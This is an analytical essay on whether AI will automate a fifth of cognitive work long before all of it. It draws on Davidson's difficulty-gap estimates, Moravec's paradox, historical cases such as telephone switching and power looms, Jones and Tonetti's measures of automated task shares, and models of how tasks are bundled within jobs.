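Some of these advantages matter less than they did when Davidson drew up the list. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning much more. In this method, a model tries many solutions to a problem, and training reinforces whatever led to the successful ones. If a computer can check the result, the model no longer needs a person to demonstrate each solution. Long tasks have also become less of an obstacle. Models now reason at length before they answer, and AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day.

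But reinforcement learning makes it more important that answers can be checked. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, contrasts law with chess in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026). An AI can play millions of games of chess and find out immediately which moves won, but it cannot get quick, accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments. The new training methods may therefore have widened the gap between tasks that a computer can mark and tasks that it cannot, while closing the gap between short and long tasks.

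A much older limit on automation has also weakened. Programmers used to have to spell out every step of a task, which mostly confined computers to routine work. Many skills do not fit this approach because people cannot fully explain them. In a lecture, Restrepo described language models as a way to extract this unspoken knowledge and use it on a large scale (*How Computer Automation Transformed the Work Landscape*, 2025). But the models need some record of a skill to learn from, and a mechanic who diagnoses engines by their sound may leave very little.

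The serious consequences of mistakes seem to delay automation more than they prevent it. The self-driving car company Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. Narayanan writes that self-driving cars are already much safer than human drivers.

### Moravec's paradox

The features on Davidson's list have little to do with how difficult people find a task. Moravec gave an early example in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, where he wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. In a chess-playing robot, for instance, moving the piece is harder than choosing the move.

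Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at it. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it. Picking up a cup feels easy only because the brain has evolved to do it so well.

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ege Erdil (2024) finds this explanation incomplete. Communication is also an ancient skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He argues that evolution will perfect a skill only if it is both old and important for survival and reproduction. Communicating well is of little use to an animal whose companions are bad at it.

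Evolution cannot have encoded such skills directly in the genes. Erdil calculates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, while the connections in a brain could hold around 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. The genes can specify only the brain's general layout, basic instincts and methods of learning. He infers that people have better methods than AI for learning to see and move, and that in newer skills AI can make up for its worse methods by training on far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime.

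Erdil derives a rule of thumb from this. The more the best people outperform the typical person at a skill after equal training, the less evolution has refined that skill, and the sooner AI should automate it. For example, some mathematicians are many times as productive as others, whereas nearly everyone can walk across a crowded room. In December 2024, he expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematics and research, software engineering, and the writing of novels and music before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. Mathematics and programming have since been among the fields where AI has advanced fastest.

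Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox is an illusion caused by the tasks AI researchers choose to discuss. Nobody has tested it on a representative sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or deciphering lost scripts. Researchers find these uninteresting, so they talk mainly about tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. He also points out that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until a breakthrough around 2012 made AI good at recognising objects. The main ideas behind that breakthrough already existed when Moravec published his book.

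This is a good reason to distrust the paradox as a forecasting tool, but it weakens Davidson's argument less. His argument requires only that AI's ability relative to people's varies enough across tasks, as in Narayanan's own contrast between chess and law. It doesn't require tasks to be easy for AI because they are hard for people. Weighting tasks by pay also removes many of the cases that Narayanan adds. Nobody earns a wage for deciphering scripts that remain unreadable, and by 2020 few people earned one for work that any computer could do.

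Erdil thinks that how hard a task is for humans is related to how hard it is for machines. In his view, brains and artificial neural networks work in fundamentally similar ways, but the peculiar mix of abilities that natural selection favored hides the similarity. If he is right, AI's abilities could become more even as developers find better learning methods.

### Is intelligence a single ability?

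The view that intelligence is close to a single scale challenges Davidson more directly. People who do well at one kind of mental test tend to do well at others. The human brain did not evolve to do chemistry, contract law or programming, yet it can learn all three. Humans and chimpanzees separated only several million years ago, which left little time for a separate faculty to evolve for each ability that people have and chimpanzees lack. The threefold difference in brain size, perhaps with some improvement in how the brain learns, seems to have made nearly all of these abilities possible together.

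Differences among people seem to support this view. Davidson reviewed studies of brain size and IQ and concluded that 10% more brain volume might add about 4.5 IQ points. Making a brain ten times as large takes about 24 successive 10% increases, which would add roughly 110 points, the difference between an IQ of 45 and one of 155. Davidson thought that someone with an IQ of 45 could do less than a fifth of cognitive work by value, and someone with an IQ of 155 could do about all of it.

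Language models offer further support. When developers trained larger models on more text, the same models improved at translation, law exams and programming. Most office jobs also draw on the same few abilities, such as understanding an instruction, noticing that something is wrong and changing a plan. An AI that lacks one of these abilities will fall short in almost every job until it gains it, and may then become useful in almost all of them at once.

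Davidson replies that someone with an IQ of 45 cannot multiply seven-digit numbers in their head, yet we have calculators that multiply them. IQ scores describe people, who all have the same basic kind of brain. A machine with a different design can be far better than every person at one task and far worse at another. Erdil's more recent example is that many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them fairly accurately, which no human can do at any IQ. The calculation from brain size also extrapolates a pattern from the normal human range to brains ten times as large, where nobody has observed it.

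However, arithmetic, like chess, accounts for very little of what people earn. Someone who believes in a single general ability could answer that machines had already taken over the easy exceptions by 2020, and that people were still paid for the remaining work because it required general intelligence. Language models are a better counterexample than calculators because they are unusually good at writing and programming, which people are paid a lot to do.

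The two views are compatible to some extent. General improvements may raise AI's performance at every task, while some tasks remain much easier for it than others. Davidson considered both views when he estimated the difficulty gap. On a scale from one to five, he gave a weight of four to the evidence that AI's abilities differ between fields, three to the link between brain size and IQ, and two to comparisons between animals.

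### From an order to a waiting time

Uneven ability determines the order in which AI automates tasks, but not how much the first tasks are worth or how long the others will take to automate. The table gives each of the six earlier tasks an invented share of pay. It also gives two versions of the effective compute AI needs for each task, relative to transcription.

| Task | Share of pay | Needs close together | Needs far apart |
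|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing recordings | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| Checking invoices | 8% | 2 | 10 |
| Translating manuals | 10% | 3 | 100 |
| Writing market analyses | 30% | 5 | 10,000 |
| Calming angry clients | 25% | 8 | 100,000 |
| Negotiating long contracts | 25% | 12 | 1,000,000 |

AI automates the tasks in the same order in both versions, and it has automated a fifth of the work once it can translate manuals. If the tasks' compute requirements are close together, automating everything then takes four times as much effective compute. If they are far apart, it takes 10,000 times as much, which is Davidson's best guess for the difficulty gap. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the wait is about seven months in the first version and four years in the second.

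Changing only the pay also changes the result, even though AI's abilities remain just as uneven. Suppose the first three tasks together earn 5% of all pay and market analyses earn 45%. When AI learns to write market analyses, the tasks it can do go from 5% of all pay to 50% in a single step. In the version with needs far apart, only a factor of 100 remains after that, so the wait falls from four years to two.

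Marc Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, calculates a much longer wait. He divides work into thinking and physical tasks, and counts the control of hands and bodies as physical, although Davidson would call much of it cognitive. Using what he describes as rough estimates, he assumes that AI needs ten million times as much computing power to replace an hour of physical work as an hour of thinking. He also assumes that the available computing power grows by about 22% a year. On these assumptions, AI takes over the thinking after about 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92. The 80-year delay depends as much on the slow growth as on the size of the difference in computing requirements. If computing power tripled every year, the delay would be about 15 years.

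## What past automation shows

Davidson supported his argument by saying that people have often found simple ways to automate large fractions of labour. If this is true, AI might take over a fifth of cognitive work without coming close to a person's general ability. Testing this requires knowing what share of the work each past machine took over and how simple the machine was. The claim that full automation would come much later depends on how many years people kept doing the rest of the work.

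### Cloth, grain and factory goods

Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785. By 1900, a weaver produced about fifty times as much cloth per hour as in 1800, so a yard of cloth took 98% less labour, a figure the economist James Bessen has made well known. The loom was far simpler than a weaver. It repeated a fixed cycle of movements, and people had to watch for broken threads, tie them and replace empty shuttles.

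However, the machine was responsible for only part of the 98%. In the early 19th century, a New England weaver with a single power loom spent 70% to 75% of the time monitoring it. Bessen modelled the steps of weaving in *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (2012) to find out why output per hour rose so much. He found that much of the growth came from workers learning to spend less time monitoring, not from inventions. Weavers could then each tend more looms, which accounts for about a quarter of the fifty-fold increase. Bessen wrote in an earlier draft, *More Machines or Better Machines?* (2008), that wages and prices influenced how much skill weavers acquired.

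Looms that could refill their own shuttles came into use only in the 1890s, about a century after Cartwright's patent, and mills still needed people to repair threads and machines. Each yard of cloth took less labour, but by Bessen's count the United States had about four times as many factory weavers in 1900 as in 1830, because cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it. His count excludes hand weavers, many of whom lost their livelihoods.

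Farming shows a larger change in employment. About 41% of American workers farmed in 1900, 16% in 1945, 4% in 1970 and 2% in 2000, according to White House figures in QOSHE's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* (2026). A combine harvester cuts and threshes grain, and can replace dozens of people threshing by hand, but a farmer still has to decide when the crop is ready. The share of workers in farming fell by about 2% a year until 1945, by more than 5% a year from 1945 to 1970, and by about 2% a year after that. Automation doesn't explain the whole decline, because people also spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer.

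In 1899 the US Commissioner of Labor published a detailed comparison of making goods by hand and by machine. Atack, Margo and Rhode digitised it in *'Mechanization Takes Command'?* and found that powered machinery was used in about half of production operations but accounted for only a quarter to a third of the overall gain in productivity. So even in the showcase industries of the 19th century, simple machines had taken over much more than a fifth of the steps, while people still did about half of them without power.

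### The telephone exchange

Telephone switching is a better comparison for AI because the work was mostly cognitive in Davidson's sense. An operator listened to a request, found the right socket on a switchboard and plugged in a wire. The operators who took requests from callers handled 200 to 300 calls an hour at busy times.

Almon Strowger invented a mechanical telephone switch in 1889. In the version that came into general use, each turn of a telephone's dial sent electrical pulses down the line, and the pulses moved a series of selectors at the exchange until they completed the circuit. The switch could replace human operators without understanding speech because callers now translated their own requests into digits.

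The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), which ran most of the US network, expected the switch to cut the number of operators in large cities by 70% to 80%. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023) report in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that operators made up 65% of telephone workers in the 1920 census. A machine that could only respond to pulses could therefore do the work of about half the industry's staff (70% to 80% of 65%), which strongly supports Davidson's remark.

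AT&T installed its first dial telephones only in November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. It converted its last exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in June 1978, 89 years after Strowger invented the automatic telephone switch. For almost the first thirty of those years, AT&T did not think automatic switching equipment was good enough. In the company's pilot tests in the early 1900s, the equipment saved little money and gave no better service than operators did.

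The company also had to rebuild much of its business around the switch. Operators had timed calls, written the tickets for billing, helped people who did not know a number, and dealt with emergencies, and AT&T had to find other ways to do all of this. It also had to issue new telephones and directories, teach customers to dial, and get regulators to approve new prices. Callers in large cities were used to asking for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, but a dial could not send a name. AT&T printed letters next to the digits so that people could dial the first letters of the exchange.

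Feigenbaum and Gross call telephone switching an "integral task", meaning one that many of a firm's other activities depend on. Automating such a task can be unprofitable until the firm has changed those activities too. With experience, AT&T made converting an exchange to automatic switching routine. Each conversion took two to three years of preparation, after which engineers cut the old wires and connected the new equipment within minutes.

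Cost caused most of the remaining delay. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of subscribers, so 45,000 subscribers can make more than a billion different connections. Operators struggled with this in big cities, so a mechanical switch was worth most there. In a small town, a few operators could manage. AT&T's engineers recommended the switch only for large cities at first, and it spread to smaller places as they grew and the equipment improved. It served 32% of the company's telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940.

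Telephone operators continued to handle long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. Companies gave this more complicated work to older and more experienced women. The total number of operators rose at first, from about 140,000 in 1920 to nearly 190,000 in 1930, because the network was growing faster than automatic switching was spreading.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied what happened to women who worked as telephone operators when towns and cities switched to dialling. They used census records from 1910 to 1940 to compare places that had switched with those that had not yet switched. After a switch, the number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators fell by 50% to 80%. The researchers followed individual operators through marriage and changes of name using family trees that genealogists had put online.

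Ten years after their city switched to automated exchanges, women who had been telephone operators at the time of the switch were less likely to have a job than similar working women elsewhere, and those who had one were more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation. Women who came of working age after the switch were as likely to be employed as earlier generations. More of them became secretaries or worked in restaurants, and most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that employers found new uses for workers whom the telephone companies no longer needed.

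### Cash machines and calculating machines

Cash machines took over much of bank tellers' routine work, such as counting out banknotes, again with customers doing some of it. Bessen found that the average city branch in the United States needed about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. That is about a third fewer, so this machine too removed more than a fifth of the work. Because branches became cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and the number in cities rose by 43%. Together, these figures imply that the number of tellers in city branches fell by only about 7% (13/20 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93).

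The number of bank tellers rose from about 300,000 before cash machines to 600,000 afterwards, according to Parker Intel's *The First Machine Age (1769–1945)*, an online history that gives only round figures. This increase, which people often cite to show that automation does not destroy jobs, did not last. By 2022, when many customers banked on their phones, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted fewer than 400,000 tellers. Tellers kept the tasks that cash machines did not take over for several decades, until a different technology began to take over those as well.

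Human computers lost their work much faster. During the Second World War, the US Army employed people, mostly women, to calculate the paths of artillery shells. ENIAC, an electronic computer that began operating at the University of Pennsylvania in 1946, took 30 seconds to do a calculation that took a person 20 hours, so it was 2,400 times as fast. According to Parker Intel, it replaced 80 people.

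The human computers' work was purely cognitive and required years of mathematical education. ENIAC took over nearly all of the arithmetic, but people still had to choose the equations, break them down into steps, and then set up the machine with cables and switches, which could take days. Six of the human computers became its first programmers. Eighty years later, people still do some of that work, although AI now writes a large share of the world's software.

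### Very few occupations disappeared

These stories describe machines that succeeded, so they may make large-scale automation look easier than it usually is. Bessen avoided this problem in a 2016 paper by checking what had happened by 2010 to every one of the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 US census. Most still existed. Some had disappeared because people no longer wanted the service, as with boarding-house keepers, or because a new technology made it obsolete, as with telegraph operators. He could attribute only the disappearance of elevator operators mainly to automation.

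An elevator operator closed the doors, controlled the speed and stopped the car level with the floor. Electrical controls could do all three, and passengers could press a button to choose the floor. Building owners were willing to pay for little else that operators did, so once they trusted the controls, they no longer needed operators.

Bessen's count is good evidence that automation has usually been partial, but weaker evidence of how much of each occupation was automated. A bookkeeper in 2010 used software for most of the tasks that a bookkeeper in 1950 did by hand, yet the occupation counts as having survived. People also kept the remaining tasks for sixty years, which is a long time, but most machines of that period were not designed to take over whole occupations.

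In their 2020 paper, *Testing the automation revolution hypothesis*, Keller Scholl and Robin Hanson looked for signs that automation had begun to reach new kinds of work. They used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019 to test which of 251 job characteristics predicted a job's level of automation. The best 25 predictors together explained about 55% of the differences in automation between jobs, and most were what you would expect if the automation came from traditional machines and software.

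The characteristics that predicted automation stayed the same over the twenty years, but jobs changed in ways that made them more suitable for automation. Scholl and Hanson also found no predictable change in pay or employment in jobs where automation increased. Their data end just before large language models became useful, so they cannot show whether AI has since changed this pattern.

### Measuring seven decades of automation

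Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti have tried to measure how much of the economy's work machines have taken over. Official statistics don't cover this, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which searches for sources and writes a report on them. For each industry, it first listed 100 to 150 essential tasks. Each task had to exist both in 1950 and today and be something people could do, at least in principle. The tool then estimated what percentage of each task was automated in each decade, dividing partly automated tasks into smaller ones. The economists averaged the percentages, giving every task equal weight.

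The March 2026 version of one paper estimates that machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. In recent years the share was about half in retail and more than 85% in computer and electronics manufacturing. In farming, machines did less than half of the tasks in 1950, and farms have automated about 2% of the remaining tasks each year since.

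These shares are not comparable with Davidson's 20%. They include physical work and count tasks equally instead of weighting them by pay, a choice Jones and Tonetti argue is correct for their model. Their list also starts much earlier. Most of the 81% is tasks that hardly anyone still did for a living in 2020, so Davidson's measure would ignore them. The list also includes only tasks that existed in 1950, which leaves out newer kinds of work. If people do most of that newer work, machines do less than 81% of today's work.

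There is also no independent check on ChatGPT's estimates. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. The instructions are still unfinished, because those for the motor industry tell ChatGPT to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task.

They used these shares to estimate how much productivity would have grown if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. In this scenario, machines improve as fast as they really did, but businesses can use them only for the third of tasks that machines already performed. The economists found that at least 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that does not come from more machinery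 or more hours of work.

The calculation starts from a simple equation:

productivity growth = baseline growth + machines' share of income × how much faster machines improve than people

Baseline growth, which includes people getting better at their tasks, was at most about −0.1% a year. Machines' share of income averaged 35%, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying 0.35 by 3.6 and subtracting 0.1 gives about 1.2% a year, which matches actual productivity growth. If businesses had stopped automating in 1950, the tasks done by machines would have become so cheap that their share of income fell almost to zero, and productivity growth would have been about 1.0 percentage point lower.

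Most of the growth came from using machines for more and more tasks, so better machines alone were not enough. In this model, switching a task to a machine adds nothing at first, because a firm switches when the machine and the person cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the person does not.

The effect of stopping automation differs between industries. If farms had stopped automating in 1950, they would have lost at least 28% of their productivity growth. If the other industries studied had stopped in 1987, car makers would have lost at least 57% of their growth up to 2017, retailers and software publishers 50%, and computer makers 20%. These losses are smaller than the loss for private business as a whole, mainly because they had only thirty years to build up.

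The 87% depends on several assumptions. One is that businesses first automate the tasks that need the most labour, which Jones and Tonetti justify with Moravec's paradox. Another is how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If tasks are harder to substitute than Jones and Tonetti assume in their main calculation, the loss falls to 57%. If they are easier to substitute, it rises to 134%, meaning that productivity would have fallen.

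The results depend even more on the measured speed of automation. If ChatGPT's estimate is twice the true speed, the calculation shows machines improving only 0.1 points a year faster than people, and the economists don't report how much growth would be lost in that case. The results have also changed since the January version, in which the loss was essentially all productivity growth and machines improved at least five points a year faster than people.

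Further changes to these estimates seem likely. Jones's talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (1 May 2026) presented revised simulations of future growth but no new estimates of the automated shares. In July, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post responding to another of Jones's talks, gave the speed of automation as about 2% a year, compared with the earlier figure of 1.7% for private business. It also used a lower value for how easily tasks substitute for each other.

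### What a steady rate implies

The 1.7% is the fraction of the tasks still done by people that machines take over each year. If people do 100 tasks, machines take over 1.7 of them in the first year. Once people do only 50, machines take over 0.85 a year. After a number of years, the share of the original tasks that people still do is roughly

remaining share = e^(−rate × years)

where e is about 2.718. The remaining share falls to 80% after 13 years, to 50% after 41 and to 10% after 135. It takes about 270 years to fall to 1%, and it never reaches zero. The table does the same for each industry, using the average rates that Jones and Tonetti report.

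| Industry | Remaining human tasks automated per year | Years to automate a fifth | Years to automate 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.7% | 13 | 270 |
| Retail | 1.6% | 14 | 290 |
| Farming | 2.0% | 11 | 230 |
| Motor vehicles | 2.4% | 9 | 190 |
| Software publishing | 3.2% | 7 | 140 |
| Computers and electronics | 4.2% | 5 | 110 |

In every row, automating 99% of the tasks takes about 21 times as long as automating a fifth. This ratio is the same at any rate because the formula is based on machines taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks in each period. That assumption already implies that the last tasks take a very long time, so the ratio doesn't independently confirm that a fifth will be automated long before everything.

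Past data fit the assumption fairly well. The shares for private business imply that machines took over about 1.6% of the remaining tasks each year between 1950 and 1975, 1.9% over the next 25 years and 1.7% after 2000. As a share of all tasks, that was 22% in the first period, 17% in the second and only 9% in the third, because fewer tasks were left. If the rate was similar before 1950, machines had taken over a fifth of all tasks by about 1940. More than eighty years later, people still did nearly a fifth of all tasks.

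Forecasts depend heavily on which pattern one extends. If the share of tasks that people do fell by 1.7% a year, it would take another 173 years to go from 19% in 2023 to 1%. If machines instead continued to take over as many tasks per year as they did between 2000 and 2023, they would be doing all of them in about 49 years. We can't tell from the history of automation up to 2023 which pattern is right for the last tasks, since nobody has automated them yet. People left farming at a changing speed, which is a reason to be careful about assuming any steady rate. In their simulations of the future, Jones and Tonetti let automation speed up as it helps to produce new ideas.

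### How well the precedent fits AI

The machines in these episodes were each built for a single task. The combine harvester did not help anyone connect telephone calls, and AT&T's switch was of no use to a bank. Each task needed its own invention and someone to invest in it, which spread automation out over more than a century. By contrast, one AI model can learn to translate, write software and answer customers' questions, and a better version can improve at all of them at once. The long delays between past inventions are therefore weak evidence of how much more effective compute AI will need for the hardest tasks than for the easiest.

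Against Jones and Tonetti, Bayesian Investor argues that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when researchers moved from systems that learned one task to systems whose learning carries over to others. The economists' data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect of this change. Their examples of work that people may keep for several decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal. Bayesian Investor expects AI to be more productive than people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires.

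That forecast goes well beyond its evidence, which is mainly measurements by the research group METR showing AI completing longer and longer tasks on a computer. It assumes that the same trend will hold for physical work. Still, the basic objection is sound, because a long series of single-purpose machines is a weak guide to a technology that can learn many tasks at once. Jones replies that new technologies usually take longer than people expect. Electricity and computers each took about fifty years to change the economy, and self-driving cars were still spreading more than twenty years after a 2005 race for driverless vehicles in the Nevada desert.

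Jones's examples are about how long it takes to use a technology, whereas Davidson's milestones are about what AI could readily do. The two are hard to separate in the case of the telephone. In large cities in the 1920s, switching was close to being readily automatable, since AT&T could replace most operators at a profit after two or three years of work. In small towns, however, the switch cost more than it saved. So the 59 years between the first dial telephones and the last conversion were due partly to a real limit of the technology and partly to the time it took to rebuild thousands of exchanges. Companies that rent AI over the internet may avoid much of that construction, but they would still need to reorganise work.

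Another difference is that much past automation replaced physical labor. Looms and harvesters did work that took strength and stamina, in which a small engine easily outperforms a person. Cognitive work might not divide as neatly into easy tasks for machines and hard ones for people. If so, the history of farms and factories would be a misleading guide to cognitive work, however well it applies to physical work.

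Machines have also been automating cognitive work for a long time. They replaced human computers and telephone operators, whose work was mainly mental, and office software later took over much of the calculating, filing and copying that clerks did. The industries closest to this work are also among the fastest in the table. According to Jones and Tonetti, automation in software publishing has sped up considerably over time. In manufacturing, retail and wholesale, workers' share of income fell between 1980 and 2020. Restrepo's lecture slides, published by the International Economic Association (IEA, 2025), list computer-powered automation among the possible causes, alongside globalisation and changes in institutions.

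People also kept doing a large share of work after computers arrived. Quartz (2026) reports that almost half of American workers used a keyboard at work by 1993. Computers eliminated many middle-skilled jobs, but people kept the work that needed judgement or had no clear rules. This is the closest precedent for the claim about AI, because software took over a substantial part of cognitive work and people went on doing the rest for decades. The comparison is also most likely to fail here, because language models do not need clear rules.

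Hindsight also affects which episodes people remember. Histories of automation include the loom and the dial telephone because they worked. They rarely include the rule-based translation programs of the 1950s, whose developers hoped to solve the problem within a few years, or the many "expert systems" of the 1980s that companies soon abandoned. Those were also attempts to automate large fractions of labour by simple means, and they failed. A fair test of Davidson's remark would count such attempts along with the successes, and no one seems to have done this. The successes show that a simple machine can take over far more than a fifth of the work in one industry, but none of them took over a fifth of all cognitive work, which required many different machines and several decades.

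## Whether part of a job can be automated without the rest

AT&T could not automate telephone switching until it had found other ways to do everything else its operators did. Most jobs bundle tasks in a similar way. If firms cannot separate the tasks that suit AI from the others, AI will have to be able to do nearly all of a job before it can take over any of it. AI would then automate the first fifth of cognitive tasks only shortly before the rest.

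### Davidson's toy model

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* uses the example of giving a presentation, which involves learning about the topic, planning the talk, writing it, checking it for errors and delivering it. An AI might write good slides from a plan in a suitable format, but then someone has to produce a plan in that format. Suppose writing the slides by hand takes an hour. If preparing the plan for the AI takes 35 minutes and checking the slides takes 30, using the AI takes five minutes longer. Once AI can do the planning as well, nobody has to prepare anything for it, and its ability to write slides becomes useful.

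Davidson added that most jobs may require similar abilities, so AI might become able to do most of them at about the same time. In a footnote, he combined the two points in a toy model. The model has 100 basic tasks, and each job needs 90 of them. AI learns the basic tasks one by one in random order, and firms cannot automate any part of a job until AI can do 80 of its 90 tasks.

He did not work out the numbers, but they follow from his description. Each job leaves out only ten basic tasks, so it must cross the threshold somewhere between the 80th and the 90th task that AI learns. The table assumes a large number of jobs, each with 90 randomly selected tasks of equal value.

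| Basic tasks AI can do | Jobs that firms can partly automate | Share of all work that AI can take over |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 0% |
| 86 | 3% | 3% |
| 87 | 12% | 11% |
| 88 | 34% | 31% |
| 89 | 71% | 63% |
| 90 | 100% | 90% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

When tasks are bundled, AI reaches a fifth of all work once it has learned 88 of the 100 tasks. If firms could automate every task separately, it would reach a fifth after learning 20. Bundling therefore cuts the number of tasks AI still has to learn after reaching a fifth from 80 to 12.

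This result depends heavily on the threshold. If firms could start automating a job once AI could do 45 of its 90 tasks, a fifth of all work would be automated once AI had learned about 50 of the 100 tasks. The result also depends on how much the jobs overlap. If there were five kinds of job, each with 20 tasks of its own, and AI learned one kind at a time, a fifth of all work would be automated after 20 tasks, even if firms could only automate whole jobs.

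The model also doesn't account for how hard each task is. In practice, AI does not learn tasks in random order, and the last 12 would probably be the hardest for it. Learning them could take longer than learning the first 88.

When Davidson estimated the difficulty gap, he gave these practical barriers as much weight as the differences in AI's ability between fields, which suggest a larger gap.

### AI that joins like a new colleague

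In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a sudden jump. He argued that to get much value from AI models of limited ability, firms would have to do a lot of tedious work changing their workflows and building software around each model. An AI that could work like a remote employee would need far less of this, because a firm could give it a company account and start assigning it projects.

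Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee five minutes into the job, who has not yet read any documents or met any colleagues. He thought three changes would turn such a model into a "drop-in remote worker". It would need to absorb the background that a new employee picks up in the first weeks. It would also need to think for much longer. GPT-4 could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words), which he equated to a few minutes of human thought, and several months of thought would take millions of tokens. Finally, it would need to use a computer as people do, including email, video calls and office software. He expected all of this by the end of 2027.

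He thought it plausible that firms would still be fitting the limited models into their workflows when the remote worker arrived. The economic value of AI would then rise abruptly, which he compared to a sonic boom.

Suppose an insurer would need three years to reorganise its records for a model that can do a fifth of its work. After two years, a new AI appears that can use the old records as the staff do and takes only a month to set up. Because the first model required more than a year of changes, that fifth of the work becomes readily automatable only when the new AI arrives, at the same time as everything else the new AI can do. An insurer that expected this might not begin the three-year project.

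One reply is that many of the obstacles don't depend on how capable the AI is. The essayist Gwern points out that an employee whose career depends on nobody reading certain data has about as much reason to keep it from a data scientist as from an AI. New employees and contractors run into the same resistance. This resistance is a good reason to expect slow adoption, but it matters less for what firms could readily automate.

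AI agents have since become common, so much of what Aschenbrenner described now exists. But Varun Shenoy (2026), in *How Do You Diffuse AI Into the Real World?*, explains that capable models do not change service businesses unless the businesses also change their equipment, workflows, training and incentives. He recommends starting with AI as an assistant, rather than as an unproven colleague, and giving it more independence in stages. This is one practitioner's experience, and Aschenbrenner's deadline is still a year away, but it suggests that integrating AI into a business still takes work, though agents have reduced the amount.

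The argument for a sudden jump is also incomplete, because an AI that is as easy to bring in as a new employee may still be good at only some jobs. A firm might start using AI bookkeepers with almost no preparation while AI is still very bad at running a building site. AI could then take over a fifth of cognitive work one whole occupation at a time, without firms having to split up any job.

### When each task affects the others

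However, few occupations seem to consist entirely of tasks that suit AI. *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations and the Economy?* (2018), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock, found that machine learning could do some of the tasks in most occupations but all of the tasks in very few, and concluded that firms would usually have to redesign jobs to benefit from it. Its ratings predate modern language models, but estimates for those models show a similar pattern. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas cites an estimate by Eloundou and colleagues that language models might affect at least half the tasks of only about 19% of US workers.

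According to Imas, forecasts based on such figures usually assume that automating one task does not affect how well people do the others. He thinks this is wrong for most jobs. Doing one task badly can spoil the whole result, as when a cook gets most of a recipe right but the meal is still inedible.

Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb (2026) drop the assumption in *O-Ring Automation*, which builds on a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer named his model after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the new version, a worker's output is the quality of each task multiplied together:

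output = quality of task 1 × quality of task 2 × … × quality of task n

If any task has a quality of zero, so does the whole job. The quality of a task a worker does is proportional to the time they spend on it, while AI does a task at a fixed quality.

Suppose a worker divides an eight-hour day equally between four tasks and does each at a quality of 1. Output is the product of the four qualities, so it is also 1. If AI takes over one task, the worker can spend 2 hours 40 minutes instead of two hours on each of the other three. If quality rises in proportion to time, each of the three reaches 1.33, and their product is about 2.37. Output therefore goes up as long as the AI does its task at a quality above about 0.42.

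The example exaggerates the benefit, because spending a third more time on a medical diagnosis rarely makes it a third better. But it shows that tasks can depend on each other and still be automated separately. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans writes that when a firm automates scheduling, a manager has more attention for a difficult negotiation. Automating one of these tasks is more worthwhile because the two are closely connected. A high cost of passing work back and forth would prevent this, but the model leaves that cost out.

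In the same model, firms have a reason to keep people in the last task. If AI does three of the four tasks at a quality of 1, the worker can spend the whole day on the fourth and reach a quality of 4. Replacing the worker with an AI that does the fourth task at a quality of 1 would cut output by three quarters.

On the other hand, automating the last task saves the worker's entire wage. Imas gives the example of a task that costs $10 million to automate. If the job has 19 other tasks that AI cannot do, the firm will still need a worker after automating this one. The firm has a much stronger incentive to invest when this is the only task left, because automating it removes the need for a worker.

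A reader of Imas's essay concluded that people in complex jobs might become increasingly valuable until they suddenly lose their work. Firms would wait until AI could do 19 of the 20 tasks elsewhere, and then automate everything at once. This resembles Davidson's toy model, but it only follows if automating the earlier tasks doesn't pay for itself. It may well do so if the worker then does the remaining tasks better. Gans expects something in between, with firms adopting several tools together because automating one task changes the value of automating another.

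### Chains of steps

The order of tasks also affects which ones are automated. *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2025) shows that a firm may give AI a step that people do better, because AI also does the steps before and after it.

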